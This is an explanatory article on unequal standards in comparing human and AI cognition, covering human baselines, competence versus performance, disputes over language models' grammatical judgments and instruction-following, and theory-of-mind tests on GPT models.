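# Unequal standards in comparisons of human and AI cognition

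## What a fair comparison between people and machines requires

Comparisons of human and AI cognition give people and AI systems the same or similar tasks and use the scores to draw conclusions about what each can do. Developers cite them as measures of progress, and cognitive scientists use them to ask whether a machine works anything like a mind. The results are often disputed, and much of the dispute is about who the human participants were, what they had to do, and how much one can infer from the outcome.

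ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which image-recognition programs competed in the 2010s. For each photograph, a program had five guesses to name the right category out of 1,000. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), whose subtitle begins "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", reported the first program to beat the human error rate of 5.1 percent. That figure first appeared in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more. A second person practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 31 wrong, or 12 percent. GoogLeNet, a leading program of the time, had an estimated error rate of 6.8 percent on the first person's images and 5.8 percent on the second's, so it made more errors than one person and about half as many as the other.

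Many of the human errors came from mixing up closely related categories (ImageNet has 120 kinds of dog) or not knowing that the right category was on the list, and had little to do with eyesight. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that its result does not mean that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

A human baseline is a group of people's score on a test, used as the reference for a machine's score. An asymmetric standard is any difference, justified or not, in how people and machines are tested, scored or interpreted. It is a double standard if no relevant difference between people and machines justifies it. For example, the ImageNet annotators used a display that showed 13 example photographs beside each category name. The program had no such display, but it had already trained on photographs of every category, so giving people this extra help was asymmetric but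 defensible.

Human baselines still differ widely in whom they represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who receive the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret research experiments, uses 24 researchers with direct experience of the tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, at least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Either choice is reasonable for its purpose, but "human-level" could then describe a machine that beats a typical educated adult or one that beats the best of a few specialists.

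### Competence and performance

Even when nobody disputes the baseline, a machine's failure has to be interpreted before it can tell us about the machine's abilities. To do this, Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), borrowed a distinction from linguistics and infant psychology. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind a capacity. Performance is what the system does when it needs to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for language. A native speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate the verb, and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has probably run out of working memory.

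Babies may drop their favourite toys because they do not know that unsupported objects fall, or just as plausibly because their hands are clumsy. Psychologists therefore devised a test that did not require infants to use their hands. Infants watched a puppet show in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. They stared longer at the floating object, as if surprised. Firestone takes this to mean that they knew about gravity all along.

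Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to English sounds. To get around that obstacle, researchers in the 1970s had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far below that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax that lets signers build complex sentences. Because the apparent difference between chimpanzees and humans remained after the obstacle was removed, the experiment strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

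The distinction can therefore show that an apparent difference is not real or confirm that it is, and Firestone gives an example of confirmation in machines too. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition programs of the 2010s, to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network showed no measurable learning after a million. Poor visual acuity could not explain the result, nor could an awkward answer format, since people and networks chose between the same two answers. The finding does not carry over to the very different systems of 2026.

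Someone defending a machine can always propose one more obstacle to explain its failure. Firestone grants that Nim might some day have done better on a more suitable test, but replies that each failure on a fair test leaves fewer superficial explanations. That seems right, though it gives no rule for when to stop. The philosopher Cameron Buckner also observed, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), that researchers can define the same competence differently and then mistake a disagreement about what matters for a disagreement about data.

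Tests that make accommodations can also be too generous. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill and avoided one that had pushed it down. Other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scene with the bouncing. The original study's lead author disputed this. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet.

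### Three ways to level a test

A species-fair comparison allows for the different constraints on people and machines. Firestone draws three guidelines for such comparisons from experiments on vision, but does not expect any single study to follow all three.

Researchers can place human-like limits on the machine. Firestone's case concerns adversarial images, which are altered or constructed so that a program misclassifies them. Many of the alterations are invisible to people, partly because the program receives the digital file itself, whereas a person looks at a screen through a pair of eyes, and some alterations are too small to change anything on an ordinary display. Some researchers took this invisibility as a sign that machines process images in an utterly foreign way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that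 still caused errors. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, an alteration had to add features that also look doglike to people, and people who saw the altered image briefly tended to call it a dog.

Researchers can also place machine-like limits on people. A person who sees a pattern of black, white and grey bars will describe the bars. AlexNet, an influential early network, can only pick from a fixed list of labels, and it labels the pattern "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people the same restriction. Online participants saw 48 nonsense images, each with the network's label and one drawn at random from the other images, and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance, and 98 percent of participants did better than chance. When participants had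 all 48 labels on screen at once, 88 percent of them beat chance, and 90 percent did when the question was "What is this?"

The last two figures overstate the agreement between people and the network. They count the people who passed a threshold, and a person could pass by agreeing with the network on two images out of 48. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate average agreement. It was about 10 percent in both 48-label versions, where chance is about 2 percent, and none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half the images. Agreement also depended on the choice of wrong answers. For ten of the images, Dujmović and colleagues picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the picture. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were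 a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 49.8 percent with random wrong labels but only 28.5 percent with these, close to the 25 percent expected by chance.

Part of the strangeness of the machine's answers came from the fixed set of labels it had to choose from, and people given the same labels tend to make somewhat similar choices. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, a distinction the network had no way to express. But a real difference remains even when people face the same forced choice. The network chose its labels from 1,000 options with more than 99 percent confidence, while people mostly could not tell the right label from a plausible rival.

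Firestone's remaining guideline is to adapt the task to each test-taker. Psychologists who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because offering a rat money would reveal little about how it responds to reward. In vision, Ullman and colleagues had found that people recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of networks declined gradually, but the patches came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches derived from the networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed too. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but the sudden collapse was not unique to people.

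This last guideline is in tension with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which calls for identical conditions, but the two suit different questions. Testing under identical conditions shows how close the scores of people and machines are on a given task. Finding out whether a system has the capacity behind the task may require adapting the task to the system, and the researcher then has to argue that both versions test the same thing.

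The conditions under which people are tested can change whether a model outperforms them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models that answer questions about images, along with 153 people, on 960 items from ten existing benchmarks. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only after it. In the main online study, their accuracy ranged from 66.9 percent with the brief view and the question afterwards to 81.0 percent with the question first and no time limit. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people who had only glimpsed the images, while six beat the people in the most favourable condition. Kang and colleagues recommend that condition as the standard because it most resembles how models take these tests. Even so, it does not measure the limit of human ability, because nobody could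 zoom in on small details. Published reports rarely give readers enough information to judge the conditions behind a human baseline. Of 101 benchmark reports that the team audited, 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit.

### Biases for and against machines

Even when a comparison is run under fair conditions, researchers can interpret the results unfairly. One reason is anthropomorphic bias, the habit of crediting a machine with human capacities on too little evidence. The classic warning is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using the questioner's slight, involuntary expressions as cues to stop tapping.

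Mitchell applies the lesson to exams written for people. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. An exam may have construct validity for people but not for a machine that can memorise far more or exploit accidental patterns in the questions. This is the best general argument for an asymmetric standard. If a machine can reach the right answer in ways people can't, it is reasonable to require additional controls before drawing the same conclusion about it as about a person.

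The opposite mistake is to measure non-humans against an exaggerated picture of human ability, which Buckner named anthropofabulation in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). The term arose from a dispute over whether animals have a theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others see, want or believe. Both sides agreed on much of the evidence, including that chimpanzees had some success responding to what a competing chimpanzee could see but largely failed in cooperative tasks. Defenders of animal minds thought success in competition could be enough to show a theory of mind, while sceptics such as Penn and Povinelli required an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations.

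Buckner marked the competing standards with plus signs. One plus means that a capacity requires typical human performance, and two mean that it requires the highest range of human performance. Buckner argued that the sceptics' version of theory of mind carried two, since Povinelli, one of the sceptics, had accepted that people seldom use such reasoning in everyday dealings. An inflated view of people also makes unequal tests look harmless, because anyone who assumes that people use their abilities in every situation will see no need to worry about the help people get in a test. A review by Boesch found that nearly every experiment in this literature favoured the human side in some way. For example, people worked with their own species and apes with another, or children had a parent nearby and apes did not.

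As a remedy, Buckner revived David Hume's principle that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. In practice, this means being equally sceptical of both sets of evidence. A criterion that ordinary people meet and animals fail is still legitimate. Buckner later brought the same charge against critics of neural networks, on matters from the amount of training data to the use of words such as "genuine".

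The wider category is anthropocentric bias, which means judging a machine by human standards without a reason for applying them. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe two forms of it in research on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The first, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability being tested. Auxiliary factors are things outside that ability that affect the score. For example, a student may fail to do a sum in their head but solve it at once with pen and paper, and a bilingual child may stumble on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere.

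Millière and Rathkopf find counterparts in language models:

- The task may make irrelevant demands, such as an answer format that the model handles badly.
- The model may have too little computation for the problem. In one experimental system, the number of internal processing steps could be varied. The test sentence was about glow sticks that needed larger jars because something was "too big". With few steps the system favoured "jars" as the missing word, and with more it favoured the correct "glow sticks".
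- One internal process may interfere with another. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier went on spoiling its results until further training cleared them away.

The second form, mechanistic chauvinism, means dismissing a successful strategy because people do not use it. A network with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person has ever added that way, whereas one that stores a giant table of sums cannot, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table. This bias concerns how a system reaches its answer, unlike Buckner's anthropofabulation, which concerns how high the standard is.

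One objection is that people are the right standard for judging models, because human cognition is the only undisputed example of thought that works through language, and because models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as the place to start, but they deny that a machine must resemble people to have a cognitive ability. They want to decide whether it has the ability by looking at evidence of how general and flexible its method is.

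Their argument does not justify explaining failures away, because a factor that could have caused a failure may not have caused it. Millière and Rathkopf say that the most direct check is to look inside the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that such evidence remains scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's internal parameters. Most disputes still depend on test scores.

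### Four questions for any comparison

Anyone who reads that a machine has matched, beaten or fallen short of people can ask four things.

1. Who were the people? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test and, if they call them experts, in what field.
2. Did both sides work under matched conditions? Instructions, practice, time and tools all count. Where the conditions differ on purpose, somebody should say why.
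3. Did matched scoring apply to both? The best of several human attempts is a different measure from an average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also mentions the case in which people answer for only those questions that fall within their expertise.
4. Would the same inference follow if the labels were swapped? When a trained annotator cannot name a breed of dog, nobody concludes that the annotator cannot recognise dogs. A critic who draws that conclusion from a program's identical mistake owes a reason, for example evidence that the program gets its other answers from the background of the photograph. If there is no such reason, the critic is applying a double standard. The same goes for an enthusiast who takes a high exam score as proof of understanding in a machine but would suspect a person with that score of having seen the questions.

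## Grammar and instructions: when people and models are asked differently

One clause can sit inside another, and a third inside that. In "The dogs that the boy who the teachers like feeds are asleep", the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", nine words earlier, despite two other nouns in between. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled this kind of agreement better than language models. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, the text a model responds to, the models matched or beat people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

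The examples probably showed the models what the task was rather than teaching them the answers, since a handful of sentences is very little from which to learn English agreement. If the examples could have taught the models the answers, the training could have done the same for the people. A fair comparison should introduce the task to both sides or to neither, and the human advantage appeared only when the people got an introduction and the models did not.

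### Two ways to test a model's grammar

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for a whole sentence:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(last word | all earlier words)

The sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" are what linguists call a minimal pair, because they differ in a single grammatical respect. A researcher can ask a model, yes or no, whether each is a good sentence of English. Alternatively, the researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, and the model passes if the first gets the higher probability. Because both sentences begin with "Every child", any difference in probability comes from "has" or "have" and the word after it.

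Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tried both methods on six models of the time, using 735 pairs for the grammar tests. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the better result. Their explanation is that to answer a question, the model has to know what a "good sentence" is and report on it, in addition to having learned the rule about "has" and "have".

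Part of the gap came from the design, because the probability method compared two sentences while each yes-or-no question was about only one. When Hu and Levy showed models both sentences and asked which was better, accuracy rose for every model that scored above chance. Comparing probabilities was still generally more accurate.

Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had denied that models have this distinction. He argued that people can recover from a slip if they get more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long one waits, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that a few examples, or room to write out some reasoning, can correct a model's errors. Lampinen's result is an example of such a correction.

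Asking models to judge sentences was still a weak method two years later. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, when asked which of two sentences was more acceptable, tended to start by paraphrasing both, and the paraphrase often lost the feature that made one of them wrong. The paper proposes having the grammatical rule explained before the models judge the sentences.

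### The dispute over eighty sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) directly asked three OpenAI models (davinci-002, davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT) "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 test sentences covered eight phenomena, including nested clauses and the order of adjectives, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. Each model judged every sentence ten times. Eighty native speakers answered the same question, each judging the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times.

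The three models were right 59, 56 and 57 percent of the time. Three quarters of their answers were yes, and none of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. On average, about 1.8 of a model's ten answers to the same sentence differed from its more frequent answer. People and models did not differ significantly on grammatical sentences, but on ungrammatical ones people were far more accurate and more consistent, and they improved with repetition.

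Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the question. They argued that accepting it would shift the burden of proof to the critics and make the claim of human-like ability untestable, since a defender could call any failed test unsuitable. That complaint is fair if the defender has no better test to offer.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences, differing only in the grammatical point at issue, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The two davinci models scored at or near the maximum on everything except nested clauses, where people scored below chance, at 47.1 percent. The more strongly the probabilities favoured a sentence over its partner, the more often people had accepted it.

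They also found that people in the original study had pressed one of two keys, while the models had replied freely and the researchers had coded the replies. Hu and colleagues gave four models the wording that people had seen, with the instruction to answer C for correct and N for incorrect. The bias towards yes disappeared in all but davinci-002. Both davinci models stayed near chance, so the original finding about them held, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people.

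The answer key was questionable too. Dentella and colleagues attributed human errors largely to factors such as fatigue and distraction, while allowing for some variation between speakers. But 43 percent of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counts as ungrammatical, and one group accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun. Hu and colleagues interpret this as real variation in how people speak. If they are right, the key penalises people who speak a slightly different English, as well as any model that agrees with them.

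Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people had judged single sentences while the models were assessed on pairs, and that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the old one. If probability reflects grammar, they argued, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad without any pairing. The best cut-off they found classified only 58 to 60 percent of the sentences correctly. They also disputed the coding. Hu and colleagues had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as the answer C, and it is hard to imagine anyone coding a person's reply that way.

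The scores of the same two models therefore ranged from near chance to near perfect, depending on the method:

| How the researchers tested the model | davinci-002 | davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer to a question about one sentence (Dentella and colleagues) | 59% | 56% |
| C or N, with the wording people saw (Hu and colleagues) | near chance | near chance |
| Higher probability within a matched pair (Hu and colleagues) | at or near the maximum, except on nested clauses | at or near the maximum, except on nested clauses |
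| Best cut-off on the probability of single sentences (Leivada and colleagues) | 60% | 58% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that language models show "strong and human-like" grammatical abilities. The reply was that they had no human data for the measure on which the models did best. Neither success nor failure on a single measure justifies a general claim about a model's grammatical abilities. A model that does badly on questions about grammar may still have learned a good deal of grammar.

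### Why a cut-off fails where pairs succeed

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain how both results can hold at once. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on whether the grammar is right. Let m be the message and ε the small probability of a grammatical slip. Then, approximately:

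- for the grammatical sentence, log P = log P(m)
- for its ungrammatical partner, log P = log P(m) + log ε + a constant

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences with the same message, one grammatical and one not, cancels out how common the message is and leaves the effect of the error. A cut-off applied to single sentences can't separate the two, and some messages are vastly more common than others. GPT-2, an early model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons.

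Hu and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Within pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time, where chance is 50, even after corrections for length and word frequency. We should therefore expect a single cut-off score to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, even for a model that has learned the rules.

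The critics then tested whether models give low probability only to bad grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences. In one about John craving a glass of cold water, they changed "cold water" to "water cold", which breaks a rule of word order, to "cold tears", which is strange, or to "cold laptops", which makes no sense. In all eight models, the nonsensical endings lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical ones did. The strange endings lowered it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth.

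This rules out treating a low probability as a sign of bad grammar. It is a much weaker objection to using well-matched pairs, because swapping "water" for "laptops" changes the message, and Hu and colleagues expect that to change the probability. The two camps agree more here than the titles of their papers suggest, but they still disagree about whether a good result on matched pairs should be called human-like.

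### Do probabilities give models a help that people never get?

The method gives a model two kinds of help. One is a pair of sentences to compare, which people can be given too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses choices made by about 20 crowd workers for each of 348 English pairs and by 12 native speakers for each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs. For some pairs, no majority chose the sentence the test's designers had marked as acceptable.

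Leivada and colleagues argue that a sentence is either grammatical or not, and that people can judge it without comparing it to another. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) replies that even if a rule is all-or-nothing, how strongly a model prefers one sentence in a pair is still evidence of what it has learned. The human data also don't clearly show that people judge sentences without comparison, because every participant in the 2023 experiment repeatedly saw good and bad examples of one construction and had plenty of opportunity to compare them.

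The other help is that researchers can read the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, which they can't do with a person. The nearest human equivalent is an indirect measure such as reading speed. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the plural "cabinets" makes the wrong verb easier to miss, and people read such a sentence faster than one with the same error and no misleading noun. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, models show a similar pattern, with a misleading noun affecting them more in ungrammatical sentences than in grammatical ones. Psychologists who time reading or infants' stares also avoid asking a question that might interfere, but their measures are much less direct than a model's probabilities.

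In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the copies using a model's internal states. On standard English grammar tests, the classifier did better than the model's probabilities. It did worse on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, which suggests that it had learned to detect grammaticality more than plausibility. It also worked in other languages. With the model Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.83 on Swedish sentences, against 0.66 for probabilities, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the model contains information about grammaticality. It doesn't establish whether the model uses that information when it answers a question,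 since the classifier had its own training.

Whether the extra access is fair depends on the claim being tested. As Hu and colleagues point out, a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could have learned every rule and still be unable to answer the question. Reading a model's probabilities is therefore a justified asymmetric standard for finding out whether it has learned a rule. But to test the claim that a model judges sentences as well as people do, researchers should give both the same question in the same format. When tested that way and scored with Dentella and colleagues' answer key, the davinci models did worse than people, but GPT-4 did not.

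### Who may reread the question

A later round of the dispute was about the conditions under which people were tested. In 2024, Dentella's group published a second study, which used short statements about who kissed, avoided or greeted whom, and reported human accuracy of about 90 percent. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the statements to 120 new participants. The half who saw the statement and the question together got 85.2 percent right, while the half who saw the question only after the statement had disappeared got 73.0 percent. The 2024 figure was higher partly because it included very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red.

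GPT-4 and Falcon-180B did better than the people who could not reread, but not better than those who could. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 did better than both groups. Llama-2-70B had done worse than people when it had to answer, yet it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item.

Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version of the test without rereading, because people normally take in language once, in order. Leivada and colleagues reply that this imposes a memory limit on people that the models do not have. For comparing scores, Leivada and colleagues have the better argument, because a model has the whole text available when it answers. Whether GPT-4 scored above or below people depended on whether they could reread, but GPT-5 scored higher than people either way.

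The same participants also rated seven sentences that Dentella's group had used as examples of models' bad grammatical judgment. On six of them, the average human rating contradicted the official answer. GPT-4o's ratings correlated fairly well with people's (0.60), and much better (0.89) when it was told to answer as a linguist who studies language in use. It agreed with the official answers on five of the seven when it was told to answer as an expert in generative syntax, the school that counts a sentence as grammatical if formal rules can produce it. A model that gets such a sentence "wrong" may simply be agreeing with ordinary speakers.

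### What people do with bad instructions

Researchers can also go wrong by guessing how people would behave. In 2022, Webson and Pavlick found that models did a task about equally well with sensible, misleading and irrelevant instructions. This cast doubt on whether the models used instructions as people do, but nobody had given people the same instructions until Webson, Loo and colleagues did in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023).

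The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A misleading instruction asked for something else, and the researchers chose examples where the two tasks had opposite answers. In one example, the first passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the second that a female rabbit is a buck. A participant asked whether the two share many similar words should say yes, but one who ignores the question and checks whether the second sentence follows from the first will say no. The team collected 597 responses online and dropped 93 participants who had finished too quickly. Each participant saw one test item before any others, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier items.

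Under misleading instructions, people did as instructed and so scored badly on the original task. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 often still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. They did "too well" on the original task because they disregarded the instruction. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. Like T0++, it completely ignored the instruction to say whether two sentences had the same meaning.

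Irrelevant instructions gave a different result. In one case, the only text between the two sentences was a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English was right to lose most of them. People still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and were correct 79 percent of the time. The four models scored between 67 and 83 percent. Webson and Pavlick had expected people to do much worse without a usable instruction, and had counted the models' success as a sign that they were unlike people. Here they had held the models to a standard that people do not meet. The result may not extend to every task because, as Webson and colleagues concede, people given two sentences and no instructions may find it unusually natural to check whether one follows from the other.

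## Theory of mind: does passing a child's test mean the same for a model?

False-belief tasks are a standard test of theory of mind in children. The child predicts what somebody with mistaken information will think or do. In the unexpected-contents version, the child learns that a container holds something surprising, such as sweets in a crayon box, and says what a newcomer will think is inside. The right answer is "crayons", because the newcomer has seen only the outside. In the unexpected-transfer version, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and the child says where the owner will look for it.

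Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave nine language models 20 new stories of each kind. In one of them, a bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it, but its label says "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. The model then had to continue three sentences, starting afresh each time. These are the answers of davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that also featured in the grammar dispute, with the probability it assigned to each:

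- Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of … "popcorn" (100 percent)
- She believes that the bag is full of … "chocolate" (99 percent)
- She is delighted to have found the bag. She loves eating … "chocolate" (82 percent, against 14 percent for "popcorn")

Kosinski added the third sentence because merely mentioning a belief can hint that it is false. The model did just as well with a transfer story. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes back without knowing what happened. The model gave "basket" as where John would look (98 percent) and "box" as where the cat would jump out (100 percent).

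A model solved a story only if it completed all three sentences correctly, both in the original and in a version with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. Davinci-003 solved 93 percent of the stories, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds in an earlier study. The slightly older davinci-002 solved 70 percent, like seven-year-olds. The other models solved at most about 30 percent. Word frequencies alone could not explain the successes, because davinci-003 rarely gave the right set of answers when Kosinski shuffled the words of the popcorn story 10,000 times.

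Kosinski concluded from these results that either the models had something like theory of mind, which nobody had designed into them, or it was possible to pass the tests without it. In the second case, psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research, since people might be passing without it too. The psychologists Paul Bloom and Tim German had already argued in 2000 for abandoning the false-belief task, partly because passing it also takes other abilities.

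### Ullman's altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) changed the popcorn and cat stories so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. davinci-003 mostly answered as if nothing had changed. The table gives the probability it assigned to the wrong answer, first for a sentence about what the character believes and then for an indirect one about what Sam loves eating or where the man will look.

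| Change to the story | Wrong about the belief | Wrong on the indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
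| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The only correct answer of the sixteen was that Sam, who has a transparent bag in front of her, loves eating popcorn. An earlier version of the paper had reported an error there too, but Ullman traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had changed the answer from "popcorn" to "chocolate".

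Some of the changes are less trivial than the title suggests. In the phone-call story, Mark tells John about the move and John believes him, yet the story ends with the statement that John does not know what happened while he was away. The story about Mark ends with the statement that neither man knows what happened in their absence, which could imply that somebody moved the cat again. And if Sam cannot read, she cannot tell what is in the bag, so neither food is the right answer. The versions with the transparent bag and the trusted friend are less ambiguous tests.

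After this and other criticism, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) made the test much harder to pass. Each false-belief story now came with three controls in which the character knew the truth, for example because Sam had looked inside the bag. All four stories also had reversed versions, and each version came with two questions, so a model had to give 16 correct answers to solve one task.

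| Model | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 70%, like seven-year-olds | 5% |
| davinci-003 | 93%, like nine-year-olds | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not included | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | not included | 75%, like six-year-olds |

The same model, davinci-003, fell from the level of a nine-year-old to below that of a three-year-old. By Kosinski's count, rewording the stories lowered its score by 30 percentage points and adding the controls lowered it by another 40, so Ullman was right about this model. GPT-4's score fell by only 20 points, and it solved 90 percent of the contents tasks and 60 percent of the transfer tasks.

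The comparison with children is weak in both versions, because no child took either test. The figures for children come from earlier studies, which typically used toys, drawings or puppets and had more lenient scoring. A child who answered each question correctly 95 percent of the time, with random mistakes, would solve only 44 percent (0.95¹⁶) of the tasks that require 16 correct answers. The same percentage therefore means different things for GPT-4 and for six-year-olds.

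### How much should one failure count?

Ullman drew three conclusions that also apply to later models. One is that researchers should start by strongly presuming that a model lacks theory of mind. People see faces in clouds and attribute mental states to the wind, so they are likely to see a mind in anything that produces fluent text.

People's tendency to see minds in things that lack them is a good reason for strict controls, but it does not tell us how strongly to presume that a model lacks theory of mind. The tendency may affect what people conclude from a model's answer to a false-belief test, but it cannot affect whether the model writes "popcorn" or "chocolate". *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), recommends the approach that researchers already take with animals and young children, which is to rule out simpler explanations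 such as learned associations and build a case from several kinds of evidence. Using the same approach for models avoids inventing a special standard for machines.

Ullman also argued that a revealing failure should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails at 213 × 261. It would be silly to say that it has learned 99 percent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. Kosinski replied that a few failures don't prove that a model always fails, or show how often it does. Failures can also have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. Underprivileged children once failed a question on an intelligence test because they did not know what a "regatta" was, and davinci-003 might have failed the transparent bag task because it did not understand transparency.

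The first part of this reply does not defeat the multiplication argument, which is about whether the machine has a general method, because an average score cannot settle that. But a failure is evidence of a missing ability only if somebody with the ability would have succeeded, and most people who know how to multiply cannot do 213 × 261 in their heads. Ullman assumed that people would find the altered stories easy and did not test them on anyone.

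Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered versions of familiar theory-of-mind stories to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar plot or had overlooked physical facts such as transparency.

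If a single telling failure disproved theory of mind, people would not have it either, because they fail in telling ways too. Applying that rule only to machines would be a double standard. People and models may still differ in how often they fail and why.

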